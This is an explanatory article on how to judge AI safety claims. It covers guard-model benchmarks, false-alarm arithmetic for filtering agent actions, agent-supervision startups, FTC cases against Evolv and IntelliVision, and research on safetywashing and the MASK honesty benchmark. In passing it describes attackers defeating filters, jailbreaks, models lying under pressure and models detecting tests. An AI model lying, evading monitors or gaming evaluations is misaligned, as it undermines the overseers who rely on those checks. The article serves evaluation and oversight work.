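| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |
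| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s |

Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 caught almost the same share of harmful requests, but Lakera Guard also flagged one in five harmless requests. ShieldGemma flagged no harmless requests, but it missed more than four in five harmful ones.

The systems did best on dramatic harms. On average they caught about 90% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, but only 66% of requests in a category that includes stealing a colleague's ideas. A business's own rules, such as a ban on misleading customers about fees, are probably closer to the second category.

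Waibl and colleagues also found and fixed a flaw in their own test. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught a suspiciously high share of the harmful requests, about 97%, and a modified Mistral model had written some of them. After the researchers had another model reword those requests, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A vendor that generates its own test questions could easily inflate its results in the same way without noticing.

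Specialised products seem to have improved. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a report on the previous version of this benchmark, found that none of five marketed supervision systems was good enough for high-stakes use and that general models did consistently better. The researchers wrote in a post about the study that third parties had almost never evaluated this industry. In the newer test, the best specialised systems match the best general ones on ordinary requests and are faster.

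Results still vary a lot with the test. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* covers 14 models and 79,331 samples, and the best model caught only 84% of the harmful content.

*BELLS-O* didn't include White Circle or test the supervision of agents' actions. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, done in partnership with Nvidia, likewise lists agents' use of tools as something future tests should cover. Customers who buy supervision for agents are therefore relying mostly on evidence about chatbots.

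### A million actions and a hundred harmful ones

As with detectors of private information, false alarms from an agent filter can far outnumber real ones, because nearly everything it checks is harmless. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions and 100 of them are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

Real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

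Share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take a person about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The reviewer will probably start approving everything long before the end. If the filter automatically blocks every flagged action, the agents will fail at nearly 10,000 legitimate tasks.

For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 10,500. A test with 300 harmless messages can't show that a filter is this accurate. Waibl and colleagues point out that a system that flags none of the 300 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, which would mean about 13,000 false alarms in this example. To support a claim of one in 10,500, a vendor would need to test roughly 32,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

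### What fewer false alarms cost

One remedy is to check in stages, with a fast filter screening everything and a slower, more careful model reviewing only what the filter flags. Another is to have the filter check only the riskiest actions, such as payments and deletions.

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on every action | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 |
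| The same filter, then a second model that confirms 80% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones | 76 | 200 | 28% | 24 |
| One filter on the 10,000 riskiest actions, which include 60 of the harmful ones | 57 | 99 | 37% | 43 |

With the second model, a reviewer could check all the alarms in just over nine hours, but the company would miss almost five times as many harmful actions. The second model would also often misjudge the same cases as the first, so the real improvement might be smaller.

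The second check adds little delay overall because only about 1% of actions need it. At the speeds Waibl and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, a flagged action would wait about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.2. Asking a person takes far longer. An agent that needs a manager's approval on Friday evening may wait until Monday, which is fine for a refund but not for an urgent website repair.

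Companies can also narrow a policy by allowing doubtful cases. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. It caught 94.9% of harmful requests when the researchers counted the controversial label as harmful and 82.3% when they didn't, so the looser setting missed more than three times as many. The looser setting didn't reduce false alarms in this test, because the strict setting produced none. It would help with borderline requests, which the test deliberately excluded.

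All these numbers describe how filters perform when nobody is trying to get past them. Determined attackers can defeat filters, so a company should also restrict what its agents can do, to limit the damage from any action the filters miss.

### Vero, Dante and Sequent

A filter can only check agents that are connected to it. Vero Security, a year-old startup in New York and Tel Aviv, finds the AI tools and agents that a company's employees use and blocks actions that break the company's security rules. For example, it can stop a coding agent from reading passwords and keys it doesn't need. Vero says several Fortune 500 companies use its product (Stanciuc, 2026, *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*).

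Dante Security focuses on who is responsible for what AI agents do. Agents usually work with an employee's own login, so a risky action looks as if the employee had approved it, and older security tools let it pass. Dante traces what each agent was told to do, what it did and which data it touched, and names a human owner for the agent. Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, reports that the company is less than a year old and is only now getting its first paying customers.

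Naming an owner for an AI agent helps if that person can understand the agent and switch it off. When an agent starts deleting files at midnight, knowing whom to call could save hours. But making one employee the owner of 40 agents that she neither built nor chose mostly determines who will be blamed when something goes wrong.

Sequent, a London startup with $2.2 million in funding, checks code instead of watching agents. An engineer states a rule in plain language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". Sequent's AI tool, Alan, searches for a mathematical proof that the code always follows the rule. A separate program called HOL4, which uses no AI, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails, so Alan's mistakes during the search can't result in a false proof.

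Sequent grew out of an error by its chief executive, Charles Cooper, who leads development of Vyper, a programming language for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into the program that translates Vyper code for computers to run. Two years later, attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. Curve is now Sequent's first paying customer, according to *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026). Alan has proved that, in one type of Curve deposit pool, no user can take more than a set amount from depositors, whatever actions the user takes and in whatever order.

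A proof covers every case, so it gives no false alarms and misses no violations of its rule. But someone has to state the right rule. A rule that withdrawals never exceed the balance would still hold if a thief emptied a customer's account with a stolen password. Nobody can yet write a comparable rule for "the agent treats customers honestly". Proofs could still limit the damage an agent does. For example, a bank could prove that its payment software never sends more than $500 without approval, whatever the agent decides.

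| Company | What it could guarantee if it worked perfectly | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| White Circle | No checked action breaks the customer's policy | The policy allows something harmful |
| Vero Security | The company knows every AI tool and agent in use, and none breaks its security rules | An agent harms someone in a way that the rules don't cover |
| Dante Security | Every agent has a full record and a responsible person | The agent does the damage first |
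| Sequent | The code obeys the stated rule in every case | The rule doesn't say what people meant |

### Why security companies buy these startups

In 2026 Cisco bought Astrix Security, where Vero's chief executive used to lead product development. Security companies have also made deals for Protect AI, SPLX and Fiddler.

The buyers already have software on employees' computers or in a company's network traffic, where software that supervises agents needs to be. They also have contracts with the security teams that would use it. Stanciuc cites research showing that 65% of companies with at least $10 billion in revenue have someone leading AI security, but only 18% have made it a dedicated job. A manager who leads AI security on top of other work may well prefer to add a feature to an existing contract rather than compare a dozen startups.

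White Circle, Vero, Dante and three competitors, Zenity, Bay and Pluto Security, raised almost $300 million between August and early December 2026. Selling the company is a natural way for founders to leave such a crowded market, and many of them know the likely buyers well. Two of Dante's three founders came from Imperva, a security company that later became part of the French group Thales.

A large company that bought one of these startups could put supervision into far more companies than the startup could reach alone. But security teams mainly protect their employer, so they will probably ask for better protection against thieves and leaks before fairer treatment of their employer's customers.

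### Whose safety the customer buys

Protecting the company that deploys an agent often protects other people too. When a filter stops a bank's agent from leaking account details, it protects the bank from a lawsuit and the account holders from fraud. According to SecurityWeek, White Circle can also flag and ban abusive users, which may protect their intended victims. Sequent's work for Curve directly protects depositors.

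But the customer writes the policy. White Circle's website lists more than 50 kinds of problem it can look for, including leaked personal data and dangerous use of tools, as well as "tone mismatch" and "inappropriate humour", which mostly embarrass the customer. An insurer could set its filter to block any message that mentions a policyholder's right to appeal, and a perfect filter would enforce that rule as reliably as a ban on leaking medical records.

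The customer also decides how strict the filter should be, but bears only part of the cost when a harmful action gets through. Suppose a stricter setting would catch four more harmful actions in every million but add 10,000 false alarms, each costing the bank $5 to review. Each harmful action costs the bank $10,000 and other people $90,000. The bank would spend $50,000 to save itself $40,000, so it would keep the looser setting, although the stricter one would prevent $400,000 of harm in total. If the bank had to compensate the people its agents hurt, it would choose the stricter setting.

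## When a safety claim is only a label

Schools that screen pupils for weapons have to balance missed threats against false alarms. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, advertised its AI-powered scanner, Evolv Express, as a way to avoid that trade-off. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims about the scanner. The case shows in unusual detail how a safety claim can go wrong, because people can count the knives a scanner misses, though the scanner has little in common with a chatbot.

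### What Evolv promised schools

Evolv told customers that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so people could walk through without emptying their pockets. It also said the scanner was more accurate than a metal detector and would cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states used it.

In October 2022 an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would stop about 500 of them every morning. If each search took 15 seconds, the searches would take staff more than two hours, using up much of the promised labour saving. Evolv offered a more sensitive setting in 2023 but warned that it would still miss some knives and might require more staff.

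The FTC's other charge concerned a test report that Evolv had advertised as the work of a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page report but withheld a 52-page one, which became public only because someone released it by mistake. In the longer report, the scanner found most guns but missed two very small handguns and caught only 58% of knives.

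Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order in December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, which bar Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. The evidence must be objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate.

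Some schools could also cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had seen how the scanner performed. No school got back money it had paid. Ferguson explains that in this type of case, the Supreme Court has limited the FTC to orders about present and future conduct. A company can therefore keep much of what it earned from a misleading claim, which weakens the deterrent.

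Evolv disputed the allegations and said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of its technology, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). That is a fair point, since a scanner that finds most guns may be much better than no screening, but Evolv had promised considerably more.

### What IntelliVision meant by "bias"

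A week after the Evolv case, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, a California company whose face recognition software let people into their homes. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes the company's website as promising "zero gender or racial bias". IntelliVision also claimed that the software was trained on millions of faces, could not be fooled with a photo, and was among the most accurate on the market.

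IntelliVision had no testing to support its claims about bias and accuracy. It had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and variants generated from those pictures. Its tests did not justify an absolute promise of protection against photos. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, had tested the company's algorithms several times and found that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The algorithms were not among the 100 best on one common measure of error.

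Independent test results from NIST were available on a public website. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* also notes that these results undermined the company's claims. Yet IntelliVision advertised its software as unbiased from late 2018 to early 2024. Public test results don't help buyers much if they don't know about them or can't interpret them.

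Unequal errors matter for safety as well as fairness. Suppose a home lock wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000 for one group of residents and one in 1,000 for another. The second group paid the same price for a lock that is ten times as likely to let a stranger in.

The FTC issued a final order settling the case in January 2025. According to the FTC's earlier announcement of the terms, IntelliVision may claim that its software is accurate, unbiased or hard to fool only if it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. Each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $51,744. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) presents the case as a warning to the industry against claims of error-free algorithms.

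In a separate statement on IntelliVision, Ferguson (2024) wrote that the company had used the word "bias" without defining it, so it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. The word might refer to unequal error rates, to the developers' intentions or to how carefully they trained the system, and Ferguson said he was not deciding what it means.

The same reasoning would require a lot of anyone who advertises "safe AI", since customers use "safe" in at least as many ways. A seller with evidence for only one meaning would do better to name that meaning.

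### Evidence before the advertisement

Both cases rest on the FTC's (1984) policy statement on advertising substantiation, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. If a vendor advertises in March that its filter blocks 95% of attacks but first tests the filter in June, it has broken the rule even if the June result is 96%. The FTC may decide not to sue over a claim that proves true, but it doesn't have to wait while a company looks for evidence.

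An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Without such wording, the FTC decides how much evidence is needed based on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

These factors conflict when a developer claims to prevent catastrophes. A false claim could do enormous harm, which is a reason to require strong evidence, but that evidence is expensive and experts disagree about what would count. The rule works much better for claims about a filter with a measurable error rate.

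It also covers only objective claims, whether an advertisement states or implies them. "Stops 95% of attempts to extract passwords" is an objective claim, while "we care deeply about safety" probably isn't. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell a company to remove the percentage and say only that it cares about safety, which would leave buyers knowing less. Ferguson's point about ambiguous words limits this tactic only if customers could reasonably read a factual promise into those words.

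### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is investigating two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the inquiry on September 30 and also named METR, an outside tester. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the inquiry began in the summer, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concern potential consumer protection violations.

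The FTC sent the demands on October 14. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Investigators can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time, as the FTC did to build its cases against Evolv and IntelliVision. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them.

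The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before possible litigation. They are not accusations, and the agency has announced no finding against either company. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The inquiry also has a political setting. Ferguson now chairs the FTC and helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government body that deals with AI companies. Anthropic, which is fighting the same administration in court over the Pentagon's designation, warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny. The FTC may have good reasons to investigate, since both developers have disclosed serious incidents. Outsiders can better judge this if the agency publishes a complaint with specific claims and evidence. Separately, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14,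 alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A company can also mislead people with an accurate number. Safetywashing means presenting ordinary capability or commercial work as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined how safety benchmarks make this possible, and whether models that did well on them were safer in some distinct way or just more capable.

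They began by giving each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on standard tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. To make the tests comparable, they converted each result into its distance from the average. If models average 60% on a mathematics test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with 80% gets a value *z* of 2. They then combined the values:

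capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w_k**z_k*

The method, called principal component analysis, chooses the weights *w* so that one score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It works well here because a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

Next, the researchers compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark. For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is:

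ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank in the same order on both measures, except that the top two swap places, then Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. You could predict almost the whole safety ranking from the models' capabilities alone.

Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' capability and with the amount of computing used in training. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether they can recognise ordinary moral judgements. Tests of social bias in ambiguous situations and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated much less with capability. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

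Two ways of scoring a model's confidence show how much the choice of measure matters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while model B is right 90% of the time and always says it is certain:

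A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

B: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.10

B has the better Brier score because it gets more answers right, even though A's confidence matches its accuracy perfectly and B never signals that it might be wrong. In the study, the Brier score correlated closely with capability, but a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy did not.

The exact correlations are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are more than two years old and answered questions instead of working as agents. The method can also mislead, because the developers with the most computing power often do the most safety training. A benchmark can therefore correlate with capability even when the safety training caused the improvement. Comparing the same model with and without that training would separate the two effects better than a correlation across many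 models. A more capable model might also score better on safety only because it detects tests more often.

Newer tests try to remove capability from the measurement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. It then pressures the model to say something else, for example by making it the spokesperson for a company with a scandal to hide. Only a statement that contradicts the model's own belief counts as a lie, so a model that doesn't know the truth isn't counted as lying. Larger models were more accurate on this test but not more honest.

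A developer could reply that more capable models are safer in some respects. A model with better medical knowledge will give fewer dangerous answers about drug interactions, and a better coding agent is more likely to treat deleting a database as irreversible. A hospital that wants fewer dangerous answers has no reason to care whether the improvement comes from safety training or from a generally better model.

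The reply is right about such harms, but it doesn't show that the developer is more careful than its rivals, because they will get the same benefit when their models improve. It also doesn't apply to other harms. The knowledge of biology that helps a model warn someone against a dangerous home remedy could also help someone else make a weapon.

### Five questions to ask about a safety claim

The enforcement cases and the research suggest five questions for anyone deciding whether a claim describes a safety product or is only a label.

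1. Which harm does the seller name? "Bias" and "safe" can each mean several things, and evidence about one of them may be irrelevant to the others.
2. Did anyone measure the reduction against a baseline in realistic use? The baseline might be the same system without the product, or a cheaper alternative.
3. Has someone independent checked it, with adequate access? The checker should be free to design the test and publish a bad result.
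4. Does the measure show more than general capability? If a safety score rises with every new model, the seller needs to show what its safety work added.
5. Does the promise bind the seller when keeping it is costly? A refund does, while a promise that the company can rewrite before it takes effect, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, does not.

A claim passes if the answer to all five questions is yes. A partial answer usually means that the seller should make a narrower claim. A company that works on preventing catastrophes has to name an intermediate result it can measure, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that its monitors miss, and should claim only that result.

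### Evolv's claim under the five questions

Evolv's claim that Express would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items is specific enough to put through the whole test.

| Question | Evidence about Evolv's claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Weapons entering a building | Yes |
| Baseline and realistic use | Evolv compared Express with metal detectors, but the FTC alleged that the comparison was misleading and that scanners missed weapons in schools | No |
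| Independent check | The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test and edit the report | No |
| More than general capability | A higher setting found more weapons but also stopped far more unarmed people | No |
| Binding promise | Contracts generally committed schools for several years | No |

The harm is clear, but "all weapons" is too broad. The stadium test would have partly supported a claim that Express detected most full-sized guns. A school worried mainly about knives would then have known to look elsewhere, or at least to ask for the knife results.

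For a scanner, the capability question is whether a better detection rate means that the machine distinguishes weapons from laptops more accurately or merely raises more alarms. A guard who searched a random half of pupils would catch about half of the knives, with a false alarm rate of 50%. A detection rate therefore means little unless the seller gives the false alarm rate at the same setting. The scanner's 58% detection rate for knives and 50% false alarm rate came from different places and possibly different settings, so combining them wouldn't show how accurate it is.

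Evolv's contracts protected the company when its scanners didn't perform as claimed. A school that found in its first term that the scanner kept stopping pupils with laptops would generally still have had years of payments left. If Evolv had let schools leave whenever detection or false-alarm rates fell outside stated limits, it would have had a strong reason to set realistic limits.

### A small product and a famous mission

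A modest product could make a much better safety claim. For example, a company with six employees might sell a tool that makes AI coding agents back up a database before deleting anything from it. The company claims only to prevent permanent data loss, and says plainly that the tool won't stop theft or bad code.

Three customers try the tool for two months, switching it on for a randomly chosen half of 20,000 agent sessions. Agents permanently delete data 12 times without the tool and three times with it. Both halves of the trial use the same AI model, so the improvement can't come from a more capable one. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable only about 2% of the time. The tool wrongly holds up 40 legitimate commands, and the company publishes that number too. University researchers with no financial tie to the company get the software and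 the full logs, and may publish whatever they find. Under the contract, the company refunds a year's fees to any customer that loses data because the tool failed.

This product passes all five questions, although it prevents only a small, mundane harm. Its evidence would support claims only about similar agents and databases, and the company would have to repeat the trial when customers changed models.

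OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The mission doesn't specify a particular harm to prevent, and mass unemployment, a dictator's use of AI and human extinction would all count as failures. Because it includes nothing that can be measured against a baseline, an outside tester couldn't report how much of it had been achieved, even with unlimited access to OpenAI's computers.

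OpenAI's mission has some legal force because of the conditions Delaware set for the company's reorganisation. But its wording is broad enough that the board could cite it to release a powerful model, because people would benefit sooner, or to hold the model back, because they might not benefit at all. A customer couldn't tell beforehand which decision would break the mission, so it fails even the question about binding promises.
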